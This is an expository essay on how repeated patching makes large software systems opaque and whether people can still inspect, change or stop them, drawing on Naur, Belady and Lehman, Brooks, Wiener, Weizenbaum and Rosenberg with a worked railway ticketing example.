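# Software too complex to understand: how patched systems become opaque and whether they can be controlled

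## What opacity and control mean for software

Large computer programs are rarely finished or replaced. The people who maintain a bank's accounting software or an airline's booking system change it piece by piece, often for decades, and most of those who began the work leave long before it ends. Some of these programs have grown too large for any one person to understand as a whole, which raises the practical question of who controls them.

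The US government treats the opacity of software as a matter of national security. In *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), two Defense Department research bodies and the National Security Agency call for coordinated federal action. In announcing the report, CISA wrote that manufacturers build software that "greatly outstrips the ability to understand it". In a short commentary on the report, also titled *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026), NASA writes that developers produce software much faster than anyone can rigorously understand, verify and assure it. CISA's announcement does not quantify the gap, but it defines software understanding as the assessment of software-controlled systems across all conditions. That standard is severe because it includes combinations of events that have never occurred.

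### Code, patches and dependencies

A program starts as source code, which is text in a programming language. People can read it, and another program translates it into instructions for the machine. A single line usually does something small. In a railway ticket machine's software, one line might compare a passenger's age with 16 and the next might halve the fare if the age is lower. A system's codebase is all of its source code.

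A patch is a change to an existing program, whether it fixes a fault or adds a function. It may touch one line or many thousands. For example, if the railway raises the age limit for half fare from 16 to 18, a programmer changes that number in the ticket software and leaves the rest in place.

The fare rule uses the passenger's age, which a different part of the program calculates from the date of birth and today's date. The age calculation is a dependency of the fare rule because the rule cannot work without it. Some dependencies are elsewhere in the same codebase, and others come from outside, such as a free calendar component that strangers maintain. Changing a dependency affects the code that relies on it, so a programmer who changes the age calculation also changes the fares, perhaps without knowing that the fare rule uses it.

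A patch can also work correctly in the code the programmer changed but cause a fault elsewhere in the system. If the ticket gates run separate software with their own copy of the old age limit, a passenger of 17 can now buy a half-fare ticket that the gate rejects. Programmers try to catch such faults with tests, which run the software on a known case and compare the result with the right answer. For example, one test might check that a child of 12 pays £5 for a £10 journey, and another that an adult of 40 pays £10. A regression test is one that the team repeats after later changes to check that something that used to work still does. Both example tests would pass before and after the patch, but the team would miss the fault at the gate because nobody thought to write a test that takes a passenger of 17 through the whole journey.

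Teams record every change and number the versions they release. If a new version causes problems, they can return to an earlier one, which programmers call a rollback. A rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo what the faulty version already did, so passengers turned away at the gate would still need refunds.

### Who understands what

A competent programmer could learn all of the ticket software, including the gates, and then answer every question that comes up in working on it. As systems grow, they soon become too large for one person to know completely. The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among running programs. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, still decides what goes into it, but in an older remark, reported in eWeek's *Torvalds Says Open Source Is the Way to Combat Software Complexity*, he said that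 "Nobody knows the whole kernel anymore". He added that he knew the big picture in each area and could tell a right patch from a wrong one by looking at it. For the detail, he relied on maintainers, the developers who each look after one area.

Torvalds described joint understanding, in which nobody can answer every question, but for each question there is a person or a small group who can. His confidence is an expert's judgement of his own project, and nobody tested it independently in that interview, but most large engineering works this way.

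Joint understanding can fail as well. Even together, the available people may be unable to answer an important question, because the only person who knew has left or because the answer depends on how two parts behave together and nobody has studied that. A single retirement can put a team in this position without any change to the code. The gap may go unnoticed for years, until someone needs the answer to fix a fault or meet a new requirement.

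Rosenberg (1980) argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, that a system is incomprehensible only relative to a use and a standard of judgement. Rosenberg's example was an airline reservation system that is clear to the booking clerks but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. The clerks need to know what to type, what response to expect and what to do if they don't get it, while the analysts need to know which other parts of the system read the same passenger record and how changing its format would affect them. Rosenberg also noted that people may understand a system well enough to rely on it in normal use but not well enough to risk altering it.

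A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot explain or predict its behaviour well enough for their task, so opacity depends largely on the task. Almost any large program is opaque to everyone by the standard in CISA's announcement, which is assessment across all conditions, but hardly any program in daily use is opaque by the booking clerk's standard. The claim that nobody understands a system is therefore incomplete until the speaker says what the understanding is for.

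### Inspecting, changing and stopping

Control is the ability of responsible people to inspect a system, change it as intended and stop it. Inspecting means finding out what the system does and why, by reading its code or studying records of its behaviour. An audit is an inspection in which people who did not build the system judge whether what it does is acceptable. Changing means producing the intended effect without unintended ones. Stopping means bringing the system to a safe state, one people can leave it in without causing harm.

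A person may be able to stop a system without being able to inspect or change it. Suppose the railway bought its ticket machine from a manufacturer that keeps the source code secret. The station manager can switch the machine off at the wall and sell tickets by hand, but she cannot read the fare rule, and she can change it only if the manufacturer agrees.

Suppose the railway owns the code, and the one programmer who knew how the machine and the gates fit together has retired. Any competent successor can open the file and read the fare rule, so the code is easy to inspect, at least one line at a time. But changing the rule is risky, for the reason the 17-year-old passenger discovered.

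People can also lose the practical ability to stop a program when the program itself hasn't changed. If the railway closes its ticket office and sets the gates to open only for tickets from the machine, the switch on the wall still works, but using it strands everyone on the platform. Cutting the power to a program that trades shares raises a similar difficulty, because its orders stay open at the exchange, where other traders can still accept them. The program is in a safe state only when it has halted and has no open orders.

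The three abilities require different knowledge. To stop a system safely, people need to know who and what relies on it, which is mostly knowledge of its surroundings. To change it, they need to know its inner connections, at least around the point of the change. Different people may also hold these abilities, so more than one person or organization can correctly be said to control the same machine. At the railway with the secret code, the manager can stop the machine and the manufacturer can change it.

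### How long one reading would take

The Linux kernel's size makes it hard to inspect. Its source code is public, so only lack of time prevents a determined person from reading all of it. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* put the source tree at 41,605,120 lines, a count that It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* dates to 1 November 2026. About 31.4 million of those lines are code, and the rest are blank lines and comments, the notes programmers leave for one another.

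Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for reviewing code. At that rate, reviewers found more than half of the defects. The study covered two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers review their own work and log the results. The pace of review affected how many defects it caught, even after allowing for differences in the developers' ability.

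Rounding the kernel down to 40 million lines gives

40,000,000 lines ÷ 200 lines an hour = 200,000 hours,

and at 2,000 working hours a year one reading takes 100 years.

This estimate is rough, and some corrections shorten it. Leaving out comments and blank lines brings it to about 79 years. Leemhuis showed in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the code consists of drivers, the parts that operate particular devices. Any one computer needs few of them, and a reader who skipped them all would finish in under 40 years. Some lines also deserve less attention than others. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, according to the technology writer sk in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, and it includes long files of hardware definitions that are mostly generated data. The total also depends on the counting tool. In June 2026,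 sk ran four tools on the same version and got results from 40.4 to 43.2 million lines, a difference of about seven years' reading.

Other factors make the reading time longer. The developers in Kemerer and Paulk's study reviewed their own programs, and reviewing a stranger's code presumably takes longer. They were also looking for defects, which is a smaller task than understanding how the parts of a system work together, and they missed up to half of the defects.

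The kernel would also change while someone was reading it. One person at this pace covers 400,000 lines in a working year. Leemhuis found that the kernel grows by about that much with each new version, and developers took only about four months to get from the first test release of version 7.2 to that of 7.4. The reader would fall further behind every year. Programmers also rewrite lines that the reader has already covered. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* reported 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers for that version alone.

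Reading the code is much more feasible for a group. If those 3,021 developers divided the 31.4 million lines equally, each would have about 10,400 lines to read, which would take 52 hours. Length alone therefore prevents one person from understanding the code, but not a group. However, developers who read only their own shares wouldn't learn how the shares affect one another. The 3,021 shares form about 4.6 million pairs (3,021 × 3,020 ÷ 2). In most pairs, neither share affects the other, and programmers work hard to keep it that way, but somebody has to know which pairs are exceptions.

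A trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognition, is hard to understand for a different reason. It consists of a fairly short piece of ordinary code and a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training procedure, not a programmer, set these numbers by repeatedly making small adjustments until the network's outputs on many examples were close enough to the desired ones. A reader can work out what any line of the kernel does, and can often find out who added it and why, but can learn almost nothing about what a network will do from a single parameter, because the behaviour comes from huge numbers of parameters acting together. Dividing the parameters among 3,021 readers would not help, so researchers experiment on the network to infer what groups of parameters do. Many products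 now combine ordinary code with a network. For example, the code may pass a photograph to the network and then act on the answer.

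## How repeated patching makes a program too large to understand

A patch can make a program much harder to understand even if it adds little code. A few more years of ordinary changes to the railway's ticket software show how this happens.

The railway agrees with a local college that students of any age will pay half fare. The software already halves the fare for passengers under 18, so the programmer spends an afternoon writing a shortcut that works. When a student shows a college card, the machine skips the date of birth and records the student's age as 0, so the existing rule halves the fare. The programmer picks 0 because nobody buys a train ticket for a baby.

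A year later the college agrees to pay the railway the other half of each student's fare. A second programmer has to produce the monthly bill. He notices that every student ticket has an age of 0, so he writes a few lines that add up the tickets with that age. The bill is correct, but it now depends on the shortcut. The programmer who took the shortcut doesn't know that, and she then leaves the railway.

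Next, the railway lets children under 5 travel free. A third programmer adds a rule that sets the fare to zero when the age is below 5, and all the college's students start travelling free. The tests for a child of 12 and an adult of 40 still pass. When the railway notices the lost income, the programmer traces it to the students' recorded age of 0. She could store the college card as a separate fact and correct every part of the software that uses the age. She finds the billing code by searching for it, but she can't be sure that she has found everything. A yearly report on passengers' ages may leave out the zeros on purpose, and its author has left too. She instead limits the free fare to ages 1 to 4, which takes ten minutes and is unlikely to break anything else.

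Now a parent who does buy a ticket for a baby pays half fare, and the railway bills the college for the rest. All three programmers made sensible decisions, given what they knew. But whoever next changes the fares needs to know about the college, the bill and the reason free travel starts at age 1, and the code contains no explanation of any of them.

Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. The first shortcut saved perhaps a day, but it slows every later patch that involves a passenger's age. Working around a fault instead of removing its cause adds to the debt. According to *How do Programmers Fix Bugs as Workarounds?*, 40.5% of the faults that programmers worked around were crashes and 33.5% were unexpected behaviour. The crashes often had causes outside the project, while programmers often worked around unexpected behaviour when it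 had become technical debt.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) blamed such systems on compulsive programmers, who build without a plan and repair a failure so that the visible trouble disappears. Nobody has a theory of the whole system, so people can learn how its parts affect one another only piecemeal and by experiment.

The railway's programmers weren't compulsive, and László Belady of IBM and Manny Lehman of Imperial College London gave a more general explanation in *The Characteristics of Large Systems*. They argued that a patch looks cheaper, simpler and faster than a new program, and that for any single patch this is generally true. It isn't true of an endless sequence of patches, because people rarely count the effort of checking each change against the whole system and against the other changes in progress. Belady and Lehman also objected to the word "repair", because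 replacing a worn part returns a machine to its original state, while removing a fault moves a program away from the state its designers gave it.

### How many connections a program could have

The third programmer couldn't tell which other parts of the software used the age. The number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of parts. In a program with n parts, each part could affect n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

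n(n − 1)/2.

Ten parts make 45 pairs, 100 parts make 4,950 and 1,000 parts make 499,500. Some faults occur only when three parts interact. The baby's ticket, for example, ended up on the college's bill because of the free-travel rule, the half-fare rule and the billing code. Ten parts make 120 groups of three, and 1,000 parts make about 166 million.

Programmers keep the actual number of connections far lower through modular design, which divides a program into parts that communicate only in a few agreed ways. Israeli and Feitelson noted in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that Linux's code for particular devices and processors is practically external to the core. If 999 drivers each communicate only with the core, the 1,000 parts have 999 connections, or 0.2% of the possible pairs.

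The formula therefore gives an upper limit, which still matters in practice because someone who doesn't know which connections exist cannot safely rule any out. Patches also add connections that appear in no design. Nobody at the railway planned a link between the college's discount and free travel for small children, but the stored age created one. Belady and Lehman noted that shared data can also connect whole programs. Programs that never communicate directly become a single system if they all use the same database, since a change to the data can affect any of them.

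Belady and Lehman observed that customers often refuse a fix for a fault that doesn't affect them, so several versions of the same part stay in use. A fix to another part may then need a separate version for each. If customers can accept or refuse each of ten fixes independently, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and the next fault report could come from any of them.

### What programmers know that the code does not contain

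In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the essential part of a program is its makers' understanding of it, and that the code is a by-product. He called this understanding a theory, using the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

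According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part corresponds to some activity in the world, say why each part is as it is, and find a good way to change the program to meet a new demand. This last ability depends on noticing that the demand resembles something the program already does. Naur argued that people cannot reduce this sense of similarity to rules, any more than they can write rules for recognizing a face or a tune. He concluded that documents could never contain the whole theory.

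One of his two cases concerned a compiler, which translates source code for the machine. A second group wanted to extend the compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The original group gave them the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. Several of the second group's major proposals still ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The original group recognized the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. About ten years on, a member of the original group learned that the old structure was still visible but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

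Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The manufacturer's fault-finders had worked on it full time since the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge of the system and the annotated code, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance but regularly met difficulties that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

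Naur therefore defined a program as alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur held that a new team cannot rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised such a team to discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

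Two cases, drawn from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew, show that good documentation sometimes fails, but not that it must. He based his claim that it must fail on a philosophical argument about rules, and he qualified it. He expected that new teams would nearly always have some contact with the old theory, and he described revival as costly and likely to produce a different theory. A different theory may be good enough for the task. A newcomer to the ticket software can work out from the code that an age of 0 halves the fare and adds to the college's bill, which is enough to change the size of the discount, even though she can't learn from the code that the first programmer considered babies and dismissed them.

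Barn and Clark later returned to Naur's idea. They found that software engineering still focused on methods, notations and descriptions of artefacts such as models, and they proposed building the design process around theories instead.

If much of the understanding is in people's heads, staff turnover removes it. In a note to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) cites Fernando Corbató of MIT, who advised planning for a 20% loss of staff each year on long projects. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, about 33% of the original team remains after five years (0.8⁵) and about 11% after ten.

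Steady turnover need not kill a program in Naur's sense, because newcomers can learn from colleagues. He compared this to learning a musical instrument, which requires practice under a teacher as well as reading. But Belady and Lehman described a common custom of giving newcomers faults to fix so that they learn the system. They called it the greatest fallacy of all, because repairs need the widest view of the system. The people who have that view have often moved into management or on to newer parts and forgotten much of the detail.

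### What Belady and Lehman measured in OS/360

OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, was an early chance for researchers to measure a large program under constant change. By 1976 it was about twelve years old and had gone through more than twenty releases. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) recorded each release's date, its size in modules (loosely defined units of code, each with its own function) and the number of modules programmers had worked on since the previous release. They left out the initial version, because users had not yet had a chance to report faults in it, and one release that was off the main line of development, which left 21 sets of observations.

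Individual releases varied a lot, but the averages followed smooth trends. Where R is the number of the release, the fitted lines were approximately

size in modules = 760 + 200R

share of modules worked on = 0.14 + 0.0012R².

By these formulas, programmers worked on about 26% of the modules for release 10 (about 720 of 2,760) and 62% for release 20 (about 2,950 of 4,760). Between the two releases, the system grew by 72%, while the number of modules they worked on roughly quadrupled.

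Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout the period, despite new methods, better tools and changes in staffing. At that pace, release 10 represents about 65 days of work and release 20 about 270. Some releases overlapped, so these figures are not the calendar intervals between releases, but those intervals lengthened too. In calendar time, the system's growth slowed without reaching a ceiling.

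Belady and Lehman also found signs of a limit on how much the system could safely grow in one release. Most releases added fewer than about 400 modules, but three added more. One of those was so poor that IBM had to issue an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two brought long delays and disappointing performance. After release 20, the system split into at least two independent systems, which nobody had planned.

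Belady and Lehman took the rising share of modules as a measure of complexity, reasoning that changes stay local in a well-structured program and spread in a tangled one. But a release can also touch many modules because it is ambitious. They acknowledged that their measure could not separate the two causes and said they used it because the data existed. The formula must also fail by release 27, where it gives a share above 100%. Brooks, citing an earlier version of the study, wrote that the number of affected modules rose exponentially. An exponential curve also fitted the share of modules in the 1976 paper, but Belady and Lehman preferred the quadratic because it was simpler.

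They condensed their findings into what they called laws. The law of continuing change holds that people keep changing a program in use until they judge it cheaper to freeze and recreate it. The law of increasing complexity, which the 1976 paper calls the law of increasing entropy, holds that a system becomes less well structured as people change it, unless they work specifically to prevent this. A third law holds that growth is irregular from one release to the next but smooth in the long run. Lehman later expanded the list to eight laws and limited it to programs that form part of the activity they serve, such as payroll or operating systems. Using such a program changes the activity, which creates new demands on the program.

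Belady and Lehman also built a mathematical model of how faults accumulate. In each period the team removes some faults and accidentally adds others. The model sorts faults by their history, so a fault in the original design belongs to a different class from one added while removing an earlier fault. The number of classes doubles each period and reaches 64 at the seventh. It keeps rising even if the total number of faults stays the same or falls, and Belady and Lehman treated this as a sign of growing complexity. However, the doubling follows from how they defined the classes. At the twentieth period there are 524,288 classes, nearly all of which would be empty in a system with 1,000 faults. Still, removing a fault cleanly may require knowing which earlier fix caused it, and the model does capture that difficulty.

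### When a fix causes another fault

Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, estimated that fixing a fault has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another. One reason he gave is that a fault usually shows up in one place, so a programmer in a hurry repairs that place and overlooks effects elsewhere. Another is that the person making the repair usually didn't write the code, and is often a junior or a trainee. Brooks wrote that, in theory, a team should run all its regression tests after every fix, which makes maintenance expensive.

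Measured rates are mostly at or below the lower end of his range. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), studied fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a mature commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for faults that appeared after release were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of simultaneous activities. The consultant Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), put the share of repairs that add a new defect at about 7% overall and more than 20% in very complex, poorly structured programs.

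Yin and colleagues also found that the programmers and reviewers behind incorrect fixes usually didn't know enough about the code. In 27% of cases the programmer had never worked on the files before. That agrees with Naur and Brooks, although the figure would be more informative with the corresponding share for correct fixes.

A simple series gives the total cost of faulty fixes. Suppose a team starts with N faults and a share p of all fixes needs another fix. The first round takes N fixes and leaves Np faults, the next leaves Np², and so on. The total is

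N + Np + Np² + … = N/(1 − p).

With 1,000 faults and a rate of one in five, the rounds take 1,000, 200, 40, 8 and then fewer fixes, 1,250 in all.

| Share of fixes that need another | Where the rate comes from | Fixes needed for 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Jones, all programs | 1,075 |
| 14.8% | Yin and colleagues, lower figure | 1,174 |
| 20% | Brooks, lower figure | 1,250 |
| 24.4% | Yin and colleagues, higher figure | 1,323 |
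| 39% | Yin and colleagues, concurrency faults | 1,639 |
| 50% | Brooks, higher figure | 2,000 |

The team eventually clears its faults at every rate in the table, even if half its fixes go wrong. But Brooks expected that fixes would eventually stop reducing the number of faults. Each fix would then have to add one new fault on average, so the rate would have to rise as the program aged. Jones's figures are consistent with such a rise, but they compare different programs, not one program at different ages. The series also leaves out the faults that new functions bring, and a team that keeps adding functions may never clear them all.

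Some repairs take much longer than average. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,579 faults in which a change had broken something that used to work, looking for chains in which the fix for one fault caused the next. In one case, programmers stopped a crash in the graphics code by restricting how the system used a memory table on certain Intel chips. The new code failed to detect the table's size on another Intel chip. The fix for that caused a third fault, and the chain took 290 days to clear. Daniel Vetter, the main developer of that code, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

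In their comparison, faults in chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones. Yet 83% of the chains stayed within one subsystem of Linux, which suggests that its internal divisions contain much of the damage. Schulte and colleagues found in *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023, revised 2026) that the engineering practices in use when programmers introduce faults depend on one another, so it is hard to blame any single practice.

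### Whether programs must decay

Lehman (1980) wrote that his laws are not immutable laws of nature, since people decide on and make every change. The law of increasing complexity is hard to refute because it exempts systems whose owners work to reduce complexity, so a defender can attribute any simplification to such work. Lehman and others also made a prediction that is easier to test, which is that a program will grow more slowly as it becomes larger and more complex, unless its developers reorganize it.

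*Evolution in Open Source Software* (Godfrey and Tu, 2000) examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel and found that its growth accelerated in its early years. Godfrey and Tu had expected it to slow, especially because volunteers developed the kernel with less planning than a company would use. By their fitted curve, the kernel grew by about 250 lines a day at version 1.0 in 1994 and by about 1,100 lines a day 2,000 days later. The largest files were almost all drivers for complicated devices. If drivers are largely independent of one another, a kernel can gain many of them without becoming proportionally harder to change, so growth in lines is a poor measure of how tangled its code is.

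Other open-source programs have grown differently. In a later summary, *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software*, Godfrey and Tu (2001) reported that several systems appeared not to obey some of the laws. But Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) studied a broader set of open-source programs and found accelerating growth only in exceptional cases. Many programs grew at a steady rate, and smooth growth was not very common. Linux is therefore good evidence that a program can avoid a slowdown, but it is weak evidence of how programs usually grow.

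A longer study of Linux supported part of Lehman's account. Israeli and Feitelson examined 810 versions released between 1994 and 2008, and their data agreed with several of the laws, mainly those about continuing growth and the stability of the development process. They also counted the separate routes through each function, a named piece of code that does one job. More routes mean more cases to consider. The average number of routes per function fell over time, which looks like evidence against increasing complexity.

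However, the average fell mainly because programmers added many small functions. If a program has ten functions with 20 routes each and someone adds ten with 2 routes each, the average drops from 20 to 11, but the original functions are as hard to read as before. Small functions can still be an improvement if programmers create them by breaking up large ones, but the average doesn't distinguish the two cases. Like the other measures in these studies, it also describes only the code, not what anyone knows about it. If Naur was right, a program can become opaque while every measurement of its text stays the same.

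The law of increasing complexity allows for restructuring, which means reorganizing code without changing what the program is supposed to do. In OS/360, periods of fast growth led to releases in which programmers mostly corrected, reorganized and rewrote existing code, and the system grew little or even shrank. Belady and Lehman's mathematical models led them to expect such work to take up a rising share of the maintenance effort until replacing the system became cheaper. These histories cannot show how much restructuring helps, because the owners chose when to do it, often when the system was already in trouble.

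Some teams put off a redesign for a long time. Godfrey and Tu reported that the maintainers of Perl, a widely used programming language, began a massive redesign because they thought its core had become almost unmaintainable. One of them, Chip Salzenberg, said that people had to learn the core's mysteries before they could make significant changes without breaking more than they added.

Restructuring also requires knowledge that is lost when programmers leave. While the railway's first programmer still worked there, replacing the age of 0 would have meant asking her why she chose it, correcting the fare rule and the billing code, and testing a few tickets. After she left, programmers had to start by searching for every use of a passenger's age, and they couldn't tell when they had found them all.

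## The view that a system nobody understands cannot be controlled

The railway's programmers could no longer list everything that depended on a passenger's age. They could still change the fares, at some risk, and the station manager could still switch the machine off. Several writers have argued that in larger or faster systems the same kind of ignorance causes people to lose control, and an early and influential version of this argument was about speed.

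### Understanding that arrives too late

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common claim that people can always intervene in a machine because nothing comes out of it that they haven't put in. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when it is too late for their criticism to prevent anything.

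The argument compares two lengths of time. If people need a time U to understand what a machine is doing, and the machine needs a time H to do irreversible harm, their understanding protects them only when

U < H.

Faster machines reduce H without reducing U. Wiener therefore wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighing factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Between games, it reviewed the record of past play and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such programs escape their makers' "completely effective control". The word "completely" is important, because the programmer couldn't foresee the moves but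 could still end the game.

Wiener also argued that an off switch isn't enough, because people have to know when to use it. He compared people who don't know to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense their position. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Understanding a program doesn't guarantee control of it either, since the factory's program could be short and perfectly clear and its owner would still need timely information about its effects.

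Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned in this way, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He still held this view when he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani. In them he called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981).

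Samuel was right about where a program's behaviour comes from, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The weights that beat the programmer followed from his own rules, yet he couldn't have written them down beforehand. Similarly, the college's students travelled free because of rules that three people had written and nobody had considered together. Samuel's reply has more force about responsibility. If everything a program does goes back to human instructions, people can answer for it, whether or not they foresaw it.

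### Weizenbaum's argument about patchworks

Wiener was writing about fast machines that learn. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted him at length and applied his argument to large programs that teams had patched together over years.

1. Many programs that governments, armies and companies rely on have no explicable theory behind them. They are patchworks of programming techniques that people strung together until they worked.
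2. Teams take years to build such a program, and by the time it comes into use most of the original programmers have left or moved to other work.
3. No single person or small team can then understand its inner workings.
4. So it produces decisions by rules and criteria that no one knows explicitly.
5. Without detailed understanding, any substantial change is very likely to stop the program working. People can add to it but can't otherwise alter it.
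6. Too many people depend on it for anyone to abandon it.
7. So nobody has a basis for challenging its results, and no human being is responsible for them.

Weizenbaum contrasted these patchworks with two programs of the time, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics. A user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer must either suspect a programming error or disagree with a specific mathematical theory, which he can look up. Weizenbaum saw no such theory behind the systems that selected bombing targets in Vietnam or ran war games in the Pentagon.

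The first two steps describe something common, and Naur's compiler is a documented case. Weizenbaum named systems in the article but studied none of them. The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker. Torvalds didn't know the whole Linux kernel, but for each part he could find someone who did. Even if no small team knows all of a system's rules, each rule may still be known to somebody, and the fourth step holds only where this joint understanding has also failed.

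The fifth step is too strong as a general statement. Weizenbaum's examples included operating systems for some large computers, which he said nobody liked and nobody could substantially change. Yet programmers were still working on most of OS/360's modules for its later releases, though slowly and often badly. Someone defending his view could call much of this work mere growth, which Weizenbaum allowed for. But his conclusion is supported only if such systems are impossible to change, not if they are merely difficult to change. The sixth step has the same weakness, since dependence makes a system difficult to abandon, and how difficult varies a great deal from case to case.

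The last step combines two ideas. The first is that somebody should answer for the harm a system does. An organization can arrange that without understanding the code. For example, the railway can refund the 17-year-old passenger before anyone has worked out why the gate rejected the ticket. The second idea is that people should be able to dispute a decision on its merits. Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but the son could read what was written, imagine the author and disagree. A person can't dispute a patched system's decision that way if nobody can state the rule behind it, and she can be compensated without learning the reason. The second idea is the stronger one, though it concerns justice as much as control.

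### What the 1976 chapter added

Weizenbaum returned to the subject in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The chapter draws on a 1967 essay by Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT. Minsky described how a program grows through patches that its programmers only partly understand, until they lose track of the details and hope that it will work instead of knowing that it will. Minsky was defending programming as a way to express ideas that people don't yet understand well, but Weizenbaum used the same description as a warning. Because the description came from Minsky, it was harder to dismiss Weizenbaum as an outsider who misunderstood the work.

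The chapter also contains a case about responsibility. While the United States was secretly bombing Cambodia, the military had its computers turn the true reports of the raids into false ones, and officials who saw only the false reports believed them. An admiral later complained that the military had become slaves to its computers. The case supports Weizenbaum on how readily people trust a computer's output, but it doesn't show a system out of control, because somebody had changed the program on purpose and it did what that person wanted. The officials who relied on the reports had lost control because they had no way to inspect them, while the group behind the change still had control and could use the system's opacity as an excuse.

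Wiener had noticed that people might want such an excuse. His book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), in a passage Rosenberg quotes, describes people who avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device they can't fully understand but presume to be objective.

### From reliance to trust

Rosenberg wrote her thesis under Weizenbaum's supervision and gave his argument a more careful foundation. She defined incomprehensibility relative to a use and a standard, so she didn't need to claim that nobody understands a system in any sense. She traced the problem to the process of programming, complexity, and the way systems evolve.

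The people who share the work of programming a system communicate poorly. Specialists may regard an outsider's knowledge as irrelevant, and coders who receive small separate tasks have little reason to be curious about the rest. Many systems are so complex that it is almost impossible to explain, predict or trace how they operate. They also gather patches as they evolve, which Rosenberg explained by programmers' psychology as well as the usual deadlines and costs. Programmers find it interesting to locate a fault but tedious to restructure the program afterwards, so they are tempted to patch even when nobody is hurrying them.

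She also described a gap in understanding that reading the code could not fill. When Bank of America designed a computer system in the late 1960s, the designers found that no organized set of rules completely governed banking. Staff had handled many unusual transactions informally, case by case. The bank had to establish rules for the computer, which discouraged the personal decisions that employees used to make. A programmer could understand every line of such a system and still be unable to say whether it matched the bank's old practice, because nobody had written that practice down.

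Rosenberg's central claim is that people who use a system they don't understand pass from relying on it to trusting it without justification. They must either redo the computer's work by hand, which is rarely practical, or accept its output uncritically. She quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, as saying that a well-paid employee can't spend a week on a calculation that a computer does in five minutes. She replied that unjustified dependence may be unacceptable where the decisions are vital, as in military command.

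However, users can check a program's results without repeating its work, as Rosenberg's own favourable example shows. MACSYMA was a very large program for solving calculus problems. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they understood the mathematics well enough to recognize a wrong answer. Rosenberg accepted that a good theory of what a system should do can justify relying on it. But knowing the theory isn't enough to correct the code, so MACSYMA's users could check its results without being able to change the program safely.

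Rosenberg considered several technical remedies, including proofs that a program is correct and structured programming, which restricts how the parts of a program may connect. She thought they mostly make only the program comprehensible, while a computer system, in her sense, also includes the people who design, maintain and use it, and their beliefs about what it is for. A tidy program can still come from a confused analysis of the problem, as with the bank's missing rules. The remedies can still be useful within this limit. If the immediate danger is that a patch to the fare rule will cause an error in the college's bill, clearer code helps, even if the railway never settles what a student discount is for.

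### Parnas on missile defence

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a US government panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. He explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He had long worked on military software and didn't object to such work in general. But he argued that nobody could ever justifiably trust this software, which would lack almost everything that usually makes an opaque program manageable.

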